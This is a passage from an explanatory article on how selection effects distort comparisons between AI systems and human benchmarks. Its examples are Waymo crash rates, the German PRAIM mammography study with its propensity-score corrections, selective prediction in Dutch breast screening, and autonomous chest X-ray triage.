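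Teoh and colleagues used an urban benchmark without freeways and found that other vehicles hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers. The incidence rate ratio was 0.60 (0.35–1.03), based on 13 crashes, so the true rate could be about the same as the human one. The benchmark does not fully explain the drop from five times the human rate to 0.6 times, because Goodall studied an earlier generation of cars and Teoh and colleagues left out minor bumps.

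A taxi that brakes oddly could still cause such crashes. But the IIHS study found only two rear-end crashes between two vehicles in which the Waymo car struck the other one, a rate 91% below the human rate. Because Waymo's cars so rarely hit other vehicles, crashes in which they are hit make up a large share of those that remain.

### Freeways need their own benchmark

Scanlon and colleagues made separate freeway benchmarks in 2025, as driverless taxi companies prepared to use freeways. They found that human drivers had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways in the same area. A single benchmark for all roads therefore makes an AI look too dangerous on surface streets and too safe on freeways.

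Suppose a taxi service exactly as safe as human drivers moves half of its miles from surface streets to freeways. Its injury rate would fall by 21% to 32%, depending on the city. Anyone still using the surface-street benchmark would mistake this drop for a large improvement in safety.

Freeway crash rates also differ from city to city. Phoenix had 0.36 airbag crashes per million miles and Atlanta had 1.03, so a fleet that matched Atlanta's drivers would have nearly three times the airbag crash rate of Phoenix's drivers. Because freeway crashes are rarer, it takes longer to measure a difference. A company would need 21 to 75 million freeway miles to detect a 25% reduction in police-reported crashes, and 1.8 to 6.5 million to detect a 75% reduction. Waymo has since driven on freeways, but its published comparison covers only surface streets because, it says, its freeway mileage is still too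 limited.

### Whether outsiders can check the results

Waymo employees wrote the studies that produced the dynamic and freeway benchmarks. The company replies that journals have reviewed its main methods and that anyone can repeat the calculation by downloading its crash list, its mileage by cell and the human data. Tesla offers much less. The IIHS result is also reassuring, but it is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and Teoh and Kidd had earlier co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

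*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among vehicles that have crashed, so it does not need mileage data. This method cannot show whether Waymo crashes less overall, but the findings are consistent with those of Kusano and colleagues, who found the largest reduction at intersections.

Another criticism is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared the taxis with people driving newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so the age of the cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

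### Bad weather and interrupted service

Waymo keeps its taxis off the road when fog, rain or blowing sand passes certain limits, while the human benchmark includes people who keep driving in those conditions. Chen and colleagues had no figures for human mileage in severe weather, so they could not correct for this difference. They say such weather is uncommon where the taxis operate.

For weather to explain the whole 82% reduction in injury crashes, at least 82% of human injury crashes would have to happen in weather that Waymo avoids. In the IIHS data, only 4.9% of human crashes happened on wet roads, so even if the taxis never drove in the wet, removing those crashes would lower the benchmark by 5% at most. Similarly, for emergency service suspensions to explain the reduction, the missing hours would have to contain most of the year's crashes.

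Selection by weather is a more serious problem for predictions about other places. Neither the taxis nor the human drivers in the comparison encountered much snow. Waymo is preparing a driverless service in Denver, but its present record contains almost no evidence about how its taxis would perform in winter there.

Crash data also omit some harm. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. For example, a stalled taxi could block an ambulance and harm a patient without any crash for Waymo to report.

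### Empty taxis and rare deaths

Driverless taxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty taxi, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the taxi, and that airbags deploy even in an empty taxi. Airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty seats probably explain little of the drop.

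Empty miles affect which measure of exposure to use. If half of a taxi's miles carry no passenger, two taxi miles replace each mile that someone would have driven, so a rate 82% lower per mile is only 64% lower per mile with a passenger. Waymo's results do not separate empty miles from miles with a passenger.

There is much less evidence on deaths. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) said the rarity of catastrophic crashes limits Waymo's data, and Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 22 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles, about six vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. At half that risk, the expected number would be three, but chance can easily produce three when the true average is six.

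Waymo instead combines deaths with serious injuries. It had 3 such crashes where about 58 were expected, a reduction of 95% (85–99%). It also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful evidence about the ways people get killed, but simulating human crashes cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only an AI would make.

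## Mammography in Germany, where radiologists chose when to use the AI

Crash statistics make an AI that gets the easy roads look better than it is, because they count failures. Breast screening programmes mainly count successes, the cancers they find. Easy examinations contain few cancers, so an AI that gets them can look worse than it is. This happened in PRAIM, a study of the AI system Vara in Germany's screening programme. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the mammograms of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

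In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference with a head radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The PRAIM sites recalled 41.9 women per 1,000 and found cancer in 6.2. These rates are close to the national rates of 42 and 6.1, which the federal radiation protection office (BfS) gives in *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025).

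Vara tags the examinations that look least suspicious, a little over half of the total, as "normal". It also has a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judges one of these unsuspicious, an alert marks the worrying area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose between Vara's viewer and the site's existing one, which had no AI. Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two submitted the report in Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 examinations, and both radiologists used Vara's viewer in 107,769 of them. The other 201,079 examinations formed the control group.

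Alexander Katalinic, who led the study, said in Vara (2024) that an observational design was feasible, reflected everyday care and could cover more women quickly. The design also let radiologists choose which examinations to read with the AI. But the software tagged every examination in the background, including those read without it, so the researchers had a measure of difficulty for both groups. None of the driving studies had a comparable measure for individual miles.

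### How the AI's own tags sorted the work

Vara's worklist showed the "normal" tags before a radiologist opened an examination, and a separate tab listed only the examinations tagged normal, for fast reading. In feedback sessions during the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used Vara to read all the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest.

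Radiologists who chose the old viewer over Vara's had practical reasons unrelated to how well the AI found cancer. A consensus conference runs more smoothly when all the readers have marked the images in the same viewer, and many colleagues used the old one. For part of the study, Vara's viewer also lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images at once and helps radiologists examine a suspicious area.

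In the AI group, 59.4% of examinations had a normal tag, against 53.3% in the control group. Radiologists had used Vara for 59% of the examinations tagged normal and 53% of the others. This preference is much weaker than Autopilot drivers' preference for freeways. But 98% of all the cancers found were in examinations without the tag, so a small shift in the share of tagged examinations changes the detection rate a lot. In an illustration by Eisemann and colleagues, readers choose the AI viewer 61.7% of the time for one kind of examination and 66.8% for the other. This alone creates a false difference of 13.6% in cancers found.

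### Raw and adjusted results

The published correction accounts for the tag and for who read the examination. It changes every main result and reverses the sign of two. Brackets give 95% margins of error.

| | AI, raw | Control, raw | Difference | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
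| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to 1.7) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | −7% | 17.9% | 14.9% | +20.5% (6.2 to 32.9) |

In the raw figures, radiologists using Vara found slightly more cancers but recalled many more women, and a smaller share of those recalled had cancer. After adjustment, they found over a sixth more cancers with about the same number of recalls.

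The first row goes up because it counts cancers found, and a radiologist who reads a thousand examinations tagged normal will find almost none, however good the software is. If the study had counted missed cancers per 1,000 women instead, the same reading habit would have made the AI look better than it is, as selective use does in driving.

### Stratifying by the tag

Anyone can check part of the correction from the published counts.

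| | AI group: examinations | Cancers | Per 1,000 | Control: examinations | Cancers | Per 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 154,891 | 20 | 0.13 | 107,164 | 25 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Not tagged normal | 105,848 | 1,659 | 15.67 | 93,915 | 1,177 | 12.53 | 1.25 |
| All, each on its own mix | 260,739 | 1,679 | 6.44 | 201,079 | 1,202 | 5.98 | 1.08 |
| All, both on the overall mix | | | 6.85 | | | 5.55 | 1.23 |

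The last row is a direct standardisation to the mix of all 461,818 examinations, of which 43.26% had no normal tag:

AI: 0.4326 × 15.67 + 0.5674 × 0.13 = 6.85

Control: 0.4326 × 12.53 + 0.5674 × 0.23 = 5.55

The gain in cancers found rises from 8% to 23%. Indirect standardisation gives the same result. The control readers would have found 5.23 cancers per 1,000 on the AI group's mix, instead of 5.98, so software with no effect would have appeared to find 13% fewer cancers.

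That would have been enough to invalidate the original analysis. In *The PRAIM study*, Byng, Eisemann and colleagues (2023) had planned to subtract each site's average detection rate over the previous five years from its rates with and without AI. This adjusts for differences between sites but not for sorting within a site, because the same number is subtracted from both rates. Vara would have counted as no worse than ordinary reading only if the margin of error ruled out a shortfall of more than 10%, or 0.6 cancers per 1,000. Software with no effect on detection would have shown a shortfall of about 0.75 per 1,000 and failed. The researchers dropped the plan once they learned how the radiologists were working.

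Among examinations tagged normal (the first row of the table), the AI group found a little over half as many cancers per examination as the control group. With only 45 cancers in total, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.0, but a real effect is plausible because a radiologist who sees "normal" may look less carefully. In a test with 60 mammograms, radiologists working alone had 32% higher sensitivity than those using AI when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36 cancers among its tagged examinations instead of 20, but that difference of 16 is small compared with the hundreds of extra cancers among its untagged examinations.

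### What the recalls reveal about the readers

Sorting by tag cannot explain why the AI group had more recalls. Radiologists seldom recall women whose examinations look normal, so the AI group's easier mix should have lowered its recall rate. Stratifying makes the puzzle worse:

| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Not tagged normal | 91.6 | 69.9 |
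| All, both on the overall mix | 46.6 | 36.4 |

The gap grows from 16% to 28%. Vara's alerts account for little of it, because they led to 541 recalls, or 2.1 per 1,000 women, while the standardised gap is 10.2 per 1,000.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that radiologists who already recalled many women used Vara most. When Eisemann and colleagues compared examinations by the same readers, the gap disappeared and the AI group had 2.5% fewer recalls.

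This also explains most of the difference between the 23% gain from stratifying by tag and the published 17.6%. Radiologists who recall more women tend to find more cancers, with or without AI, and a comparison by tag alone counts those extra detections as a gain from the software.

A second possible reason is that the published method gives some readers more weight than others, and Vara may have helped the more heavily weighted readers less. But Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with other weights, so this probably matters less than the readers' own habits.

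### Blocking two paths

Eisemann and colleagues drew a causal graph to decide what to adjust for. The graph has two back-door paths between AI use and cancer detection.

One confounding path runs through the tag. A cancer in the breast makes a normal tag less likely, and radiologists are less likely to use Vara when that tag is missing. The cancer also makes it more likely that somebody finds cancer. Comparing examinations with the same tag blocks this path. Comparing only women who have cancer would block it too, but that isn't possible because nobody knows about the cancers that both readers missed.

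The readers can also bias the comparison, because they differ both in how often they use Vara and in how many cancers they find. The study treats each combination of two or three radiologists who read together as one "reader set", and there were 547 sets. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave a gain of 19.0%.

Other differences between the women had little effect on the result. Dense breast tissue, which makes cancers harder to see, was more common in the AI group (36.4% versus 31.4%). Also adjusting for density, age, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist left the gain at 17.6%.

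### Propensity scores and overlap weights

Stratifying directly by tag and reader set would have spread 2,881 cancers across 1,094 cells, an average of fewer than three per cell, so the study used propensity scores instead. It used logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate each examination's propensity score e, the probability that it would go to the AI group given its tag and reader set.

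The usual next step is inverse weighting, which weights each AI examination by 1/e and each control examination by 1/(1 − e) so that each group represents everyone. The result becomes unreliable when e is close to 0 or 1. If a reader set uses Vara 99% of the time, each of its rare control examinations counts 100 times, and one cancer among them can change the result substantially.

PRAIM had many extreme scores. By the published counts, 62 reader sets appear only in the AI group, 160 only in the control group, and 325 in both.

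Overlap weighting avoids the problem by weighting each examination by the probability that it would have gone to the other group. An AI examination gets a weight of 1 − e and a control examination gets a weight of e, so no weight can exceed 1.

| Propensity score e | Weight of an AI examination | Weight of a control examination | Weight of a control examination under inverse weighting | Influence on the result per examination read |
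|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 4% |

The last column is proportional to e × (1 − e), scaled so that an even split equals 100%. Readers who nearly always made the same choice have little influence because there are few cases where they made the other choice to compare against.

An invented example shows the method at work. Two pairs of radiologists read 1,000 examinations each, and the AI has no effect on recalls. Pair A recalls 50 women per 1,000 and uses the AI for 80% of its examinations. Pair B recalls 30 per 1,000 and uses it for 40%. The raw recall rates are then

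AI: (800 × 50 + 400 × 30) / 1,200 = 43.3

Control: (200 × 50 + 600 × 30) / 800 = 35.0

The AI seems to raise recalls by 24%. With overlap weights, pair A's 800 AI examinations count 0.2 each and its 200 control examinations count 0.8 each, so both sets total 160. Pair B's 400 AI examinations and 600 control examinations both total 240 after weighting. The AI and control groups are now each 40% pair A and 60% pair B, and both have a recall rate of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38, which removes the false difference.

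The 17.6% applies to a narrower set of examinations, those that could easily have been read either with or without the AI, mostly by radiologists who used both viewers. It does not describe German screening as a whole or the examinations on which radiologists now use Vara. It may not hold for radiologists who avoid the software or for those who would never read without it.

The correction also widens the margin of error. If chance were the only source of error, the gain from stratifying by tag would be between roughly 15% and 33%, but the published range is 5.7% to 30.8%.

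Eisemann and colleagues simulated the reading habit, tried several methods on the simulated data, and chose overlap weighting because it was the only one that removed the bias and still had enough statistical power. On the real data, inverse weighting without the most extreme scores gave similar results, as did stratification by reader set and tag. The stratification result is reassuring because some radiologists sorted by tag and others did not, and stratification lets the tag's influence vary between reader sets.

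### The placebo test

A placebo test replaces the real treatment with one that cannot work and repeats the analysis. If an effect still appears, something other than the treatment is producing it. Eisemann and colleagues kept the reading habit, substituted a placebo for the AI and found an average difference of 0.8% in cancers detected (−9.9% to 11.6%). They concluded that no confounding remained.

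The average is close to zero, as it should be, so the method does not seem to produce a false benefit when radiologists behave as the researchers believe they did. But "no confounding" is too strong a claim, because an interval reaching about 10% in both directions is weak evidence against a bias of a few per cent. The test also makes all the model's assumptions, so it cannot detect a habit among radiologists that the model leaves out.

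Cicchino's slow-road check on driver assistance was harder to pass because it used real crashes and could reveal differences that her main comparison had not accounted for.

### What a two-level tag can miss

The tag divides examinations into only two groups, and the untagged ones range from slightly unusual to obviously cancerous. This is harmless if the tag was the only thing about an examination that affected which viewer the radiologists chose. The same readers would then have been equally likely to use Vara for any two untagged examinations, whatever the images showed.

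Adjusting for the tag does not remove the bias if radiologists also chose a viewer based on what they saw in the images. For example, a radiologist might open an untagged examination in Vara, notice a lump and move to the old viewer for its zoom. The viewer used to submit the report determines the group, so the cancer would count for the control group. The true benefit would then be larger than 17.6%.

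One published result fits that explanation. After adjustment, the AI group had 29% fewer grade 3 cancers (range 1% to 48% fewer), which look the most abnormal and usually grow the fastest. An extra alert seems unlikely to make radiologists find fewer of these cancers, and radiologists might have read the more conspicuous tumours in the old viewer. But this is one of many subgroups, the range barely excludes zero, and more cancers in the AI group had no recorded grade.

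The safety-net data suggest the opposite. In both groups, the software recorded which examinations met its threshold for an alert, even when nobody saw one. These made up 3.7% of untagged examinations in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, so the share of the most suspicious cases was about 12% higher in the AI group. If half of the control group's untagged cancers were in such examinations, this imbalance would account for about 6 percentage points of the 23% gain estimated by stratifying by tag. The imbalance could also reflect a difference between reader sets, in which case the published 17.6% already allows for it.

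Eisemann and colleagues released an open data set, under the same title as their paper, that marks each of these examinations. An analyst could use it to settle the question by replacing the two-level tag with three levels and checking whether the 17.6% figure changes.

The control group was also partly exposed to AI. A radiologist who moved the untagged examinations to the old viewer already knew that the software had not tagged them as normal, and so may have read them more carefully. This would make the measured benefit too small.

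### The cancers behind the alerts

The benefit can be estimated without the control group. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. That is 0.8 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7).

Some of these cancers might have been found without the alerts, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have been missed. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers used Vara, and the other may have spotted the same cancer unaided. The figure of 204 is therefore closer to a maximum for the number of cancers found because of the alerts, and the roughly 16 cancers that may have been missed in mammograms tagged normal should be subtracted from it. Even so, the count makes it unlikely that a faulty correction explains the whole gain.

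### Vara's part in the study

Vara paid for the study and helped design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the paper. Eisemann and colleagues disclose that three of the 14 authors are Vara employees with stock options and five are radiologists who were customers of the company. Katalinic has received consulting and speaking fees from Vara. Two researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis, and Vara employees reviewed it.

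The researchers chose the final method after learning about the reading habit, and the change favoured the sponsor on both main outcomes. They added the causal graph analysis to the public files only in October 2024, at the journal's third round of revision, according to the change log of *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI"* (Eisemann and Baltus, 2024).

The increase in cancers found is easy to defend, since the cruder correction by tag gives an even larger gain, but the recall result depends entirely on the adjustment for readers. Vara's *AI-Supported Mammography Revolutionizes Breast Cancer Detection* (2025) advertised 17.6% better detection "without increasing false positives". The raw figures are 38 false alarms per 1,000 women in the AI group and 32 in the control group, and the adjusted figures are 31 and 33. The adjustment is reasonable, and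 the public data and code let others repeat it, but without it the figures would not support the company's claim about false positives.

### Finding more cancers and preventing harm

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some would never have caused harm, and finding those leads only to needless treatment. After adjustment, DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, an increase of 68% (30% to 117%). Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase of 8% (−4% to 21%).

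The adjusted increase in DCIS detection was 0.6 per 1,000 (0.3 to 0.8), which is also more than the alerts can explain, since they led to 61 cases, or 0.2 per 1,000. The software may have helped less directly, for instance by leaving radiologists more time for difficult images. Differences between the groups that the correction missed could also explain the gap.

A better measure of benefit is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. If Vara finds dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues said measuring this would take two to three years of follow-up. The University of Lübeck lists the project as completed in April 2025, with the original paper as its only publication. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned the use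 of a different AI system, had 12% fewer interval cancers with AI.

For PRAIM, a raw comparison of interval cancers would probably favor the AI, the opposite of the bias in the raw comparison of cancers found. The AI group has more women whose examinations the software tagged normal, and these women should be less likely to develop cancer before the next screening. The group could therefore have fewer interval cancers even if Vara had prevented none.

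## AI that reads only the mammograms it is confident about

In PRAIM, radiologists decided which examinations to read with the AI. In some other systems, the model's own confidence determines this. The model answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person, which machine-learning researchers call selective prediction. Such a system selects easy cases, because a model tends to be confident on cases that are easy for it, and these are often easy for people too.

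*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) dates the idea of abstention to the 1970s. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes Chow's rule, under which a model gives the most probable answer only if its confidence is high enough to justify the expected loss from an error.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on that share. Write f(x) for the model's answer to case x and y for the truth, and let g(x) be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it hands the case over. Then

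coverage = P[g(X) = 1]

selective risk = P[f(X) ≠ Y | g(X) = 1]

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) gives a more general version in which some errors can count more than others. Both quantities can be measured by counting cases. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 19 of those 700 wrong has a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 19 / 700 = 2.7%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) repeats this count at every threshold and plots the results as a risk–coverage curve.

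In the invented example below, an AI and a radiologist judge the same 1,000 scans.

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI's errors | Radiologist's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 400 | 4 | 2 |
| High | 300 | 15 | 12 |
| Low | 200 | 30 | 24 |
| Very low | 100 | 35 | 28 |
| All | 1,000 | 84 | 66 |

The AI is right about 91.6% of all the scans. If it hands over the 100 it is least sure of, its accuracy on the rest is 94.6%. Its accuracy rises to 97.3% when it reads only the 70% of scans it is most confident about (70% coverage), and to 99.0% at 40% coverage, with no change to the model. An accuracy figure therefore means very little unless the coverage is reported with it.

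Suppose the AI keeps the 700 scans in the top two rows. It is right on 97.3% of them, while the radiologist is right on 98.0% of the same scans. The AI looks better only when its 97.3% is compared with the radiologist's overall accuracy of 93.4%, which includes the 300 hard scans that the AI handed over.

The new pathway as a whole produces 71 errors: 19 by the AI on its 700 scans and 52 by the radiologist on the other 300. The radiologist made 66 errors when reading every scan.

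The radiologist's accuracy drops from 93.4% to 82.7% because only the hard scans are left. A hospital manager comparing the two records after the change would see 97.3% for the AI and 82.7% for the radiologist, and might give the AI even more work although it is the weaker reader.

The comparison on the same scans and the comparison of pathways are closely related. With c for coverage,

change in overall error rate = c × (AI's rate − people's rate, on the cases the AI keeps) + (1 − c) × (people's new rate − their old rate, on the cases it hands over)

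In the example, this is 0.7 × (2.71% − 2.00%) + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5 percentage points, or five extra errors per 1,000 scans. Comparing both readers on the same scans measures only the first term, so a comparison of pathways is needed to include any change in how people read the cases they have left.

### How the Dutch study chose its cases

Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center led a study of selective prediction in breast screening, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published in its journal *Radiology*. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the researchers used 41,469 examinations from Utrecht, made between 2003 and 2018. Two radiologists had already read each one, so the researchers could simulate an AI taking over some of the reading.

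The AI looks for suspicious regions in the images, estimates the probability that each is malignant, and combines these estimates into one score for the examination. The researchers tried eight measures of its uncertainty, according to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*. Some relied on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs an image through the network many times with random parts switched off to see how much the answers vary. The best measure was the entropy of the mean probability, p, for the most suspicious region:

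H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50%, and it approaches 0 as p nears 0% or 100%. A region with a 5% probability of malignancy and one with a 95% probability both have an entropy of 0.29. The AI can therefore be as certain that a woman needs further tests as that she does not. PRAIM's normal tag, by contrast, marked only examinations that looked unsuspicious. In the Dutch data, cancer was about as common among the certain examinations (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6), so the certain examinations were not simply those of healthier women.

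Hybrid reading uses one threshold for entropy and another for the malignancy score. If entropy is above its threshold, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Otherwise the AI decides alone, and recalls the woman if her malignancy score is above the other threshold. The researchers used half of the data to choose the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading did.

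They then tested those thresholds on the other half. Thresholds fit the quirks of the cases used to set them, so testing on the same cases would have overstated the system's performance. For the same reason, they kept all of each woman's examinations in the same half.

| | Hybrid reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 61.9% | 100% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
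| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.6 | 23.9 |

The test half had about 20,700 examinations, so a difference of 0.1 per 1,000 is about two cancers. The comparison of pathways is fair and supports the claim that the AI could take over 38% of the examinations with little or no loss in cancers found. The same AI reading every examination alone would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find as many cancers as the radiologists.

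### The same AI against two different benchmarks

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. A reader can easily raise one by letting the other fall, so the researchers compared sensitivity at equal specificity. The table combines their results for the examinations the AI was confident about with the results that AJMC's *AI assisted mammogram readings reduce radiologist workload maintain performance* reports for all examinations. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published rates and group sizes.

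| Examinations | AI's sensitivity | Double reading's sensitivity | Double reading's recalls per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.6% | 72.3% | 23.9 |
| AI certain | 85.4% | 88.9% | about 12 |
| AI uncertain | lower than double reading's | about 61% | about 31 |

Comparing the AI's 85.4% with the radiologists' 72.3% would make the AI look 13 points better, but it was 3.5 points worse than the radiologists on the same examinations. That gap is about three of the roughly 77 cancers in the group, too few to show whether the AI was really worse.

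The same unfair comparison is easy to make with an earlier paper from the same group. *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024) tested a network on 6,477 suspicious regions. The network's sensitivity was 92.1% on all the regions and about 97% on the half with its most certain predictions. Double reading had a sensitivity of 90.9% on all the regions. Comparing the two on all the regions gives the network an advantage of about one point, well within the margin of error. Comparing the network's 97% with double reading's 90.9% would make the advantage look like six points.

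### What is left for the radiologists

Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about. In a simulation that reuses the radiologists' old decisions, having them read only those examinations lowers their sensitivity from 72% to about 61% and raises their recall rate from 24 to about 31 per 1,000, even though their reading has not changed. A screening service that adopted hybrid reading but kept its old targets would wrongly conclude that its radiologists had got worse.

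In a real clinic, radiologists who know that the AI was uncertain about every examination they read might also become more careful or more tired. The uncertain examinations include more women with dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, so removing 38% of examinations would probably save less than 38% of the reading time. The Dutch study did not measure either effect.

Other studies suggest that AI's effect on human readers can be large enough to change screening results. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024) simulated five pathways with Australian data. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's suggestion, made results worse when several readers shared the decision but better when one person read alone. Using the AI as a second reader or as a filter for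 high-confidence cases improved on current screening.

So an AI that performs worse than radiologists overall can still improve screening. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports an example in which the AI cleared normal examinations and helped radiologists with the rest. Sensitivity was 84.6% for the AI alone, 87.2% for the average radiologist and 89.8% for the combination, which also had the highest specificity.

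The number of missed cancers also depends on how many examinations the AI handles. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used an AI to score 122,969 Norwegian examinations from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. Treating scores of 1 to 5 as normal would have halved the reading and lowered the detection rate from 0.61% to 0.60%, or roughly a dozen fewer cancers detected. Treating scores of 1 to 9 as normal would have lowered it to 0.53%, or about 100 fewer.

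### Examinations the AI refuses

Some selection happens before the AI produces a confidence score. In the British GEMINI study, the AI did not read 1,260 examinations (10.4%) because they met its exclusion criteria, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Those examinations still need a human reader, so a service should count them when it calculates coverage.

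A computer fault in the same study kept the images of another 4,992 women from the AI. This did little to bias the comparison, because the fault was unrelated to how hard the images were to read. Radiologists found cancer at almost the same rate with and without the fault (10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000). Exclusion criteria could bias the comparison more, because whatever makes an image unsuitable for the AI may also make it harder for people to read.

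### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Some systems report normal chest X-rays on their own and leave everything else to radiologists. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such systems in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Their counts, some of which they reconstructed from published accuracy figures, show that selective risk can be badly misleading when disease is rare.

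| | Indian study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,012,851 | 1,529 |
| Abnormal X-rays | 3,033 | 1,100 |
| X-rays the AI cleared | 1,010,825 | 130 |
| Abnormal X-rays among those cleared | 1,011 | 10 |
| Selective risk | 0.1% | 7.7% |
| Share of abnormal X-rays missed | 33% | 0.9% |

The Indian system looks 77 times safer by selective risk, but it missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Only 0.3% of its X-rays were abnormal, compared with 72% in the Danish hospitals, so a program that called all the Indian X-rays normal would have been wrong 0.3% of the time.

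A comparison on the same cases is still unfair if one reader flags far more of them than the other. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* covers the same Danish study, in which the AI and the radiologists judged the same patients. The AI flagged 309 of the 429 normal X-rays, and a reader that flags so many normal X-rays will also flag almost all the abnormal ones.

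A later Danish study of 1,961 patients found that the AI missed critical findings in 2.2% of abnormal X-rays, while radiologists' reports missed them in 1.1%, according to HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray*. Louis Plesner, who led the study, concluded that an AI must be more sensitive than radiologists before it reports alone, because its mistakes tend to be more serious.

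*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence, from a silent trial in which the AI ran at several centres without affecting anyone's care. The AI agreed with radiologists that 18.5% of the X-rays were normal. Experts reviewed the disagreements and removed 412 caused by software misreading the radiologists' reports. That left 31 clinically significant misses, an estimated rate of 0.05%. As in the Indian study, a rate that low should be read alongside the number of abnormal X-rays.

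### Cancers that surface years later

Once an AI clears examinations in real use, nobody else looks at them. Further tests reveal its false alarms within weeks, but a cancer it missed is found only when the woman notices a lump or returns for her next screening. At first, then, the AI's record on cleared examinations will look perfect. The Dutch researchers avoided this problem because radiologists had read every examination and the study had two years of follow-up.

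Short follow-up can also make an AI look less accurate than it is. If it flags a cancer that the radiologists overlooked, researchers will record a false alarm until the cancer is diagnosed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed 115,973 British mammograms for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first human reader's was 43.7%. The AI had flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

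Such a warning does not always help the patient. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, radiologists who settled disagreements between the AI and a human reader overruled the AI's recall of some women whose cancers appeared later.

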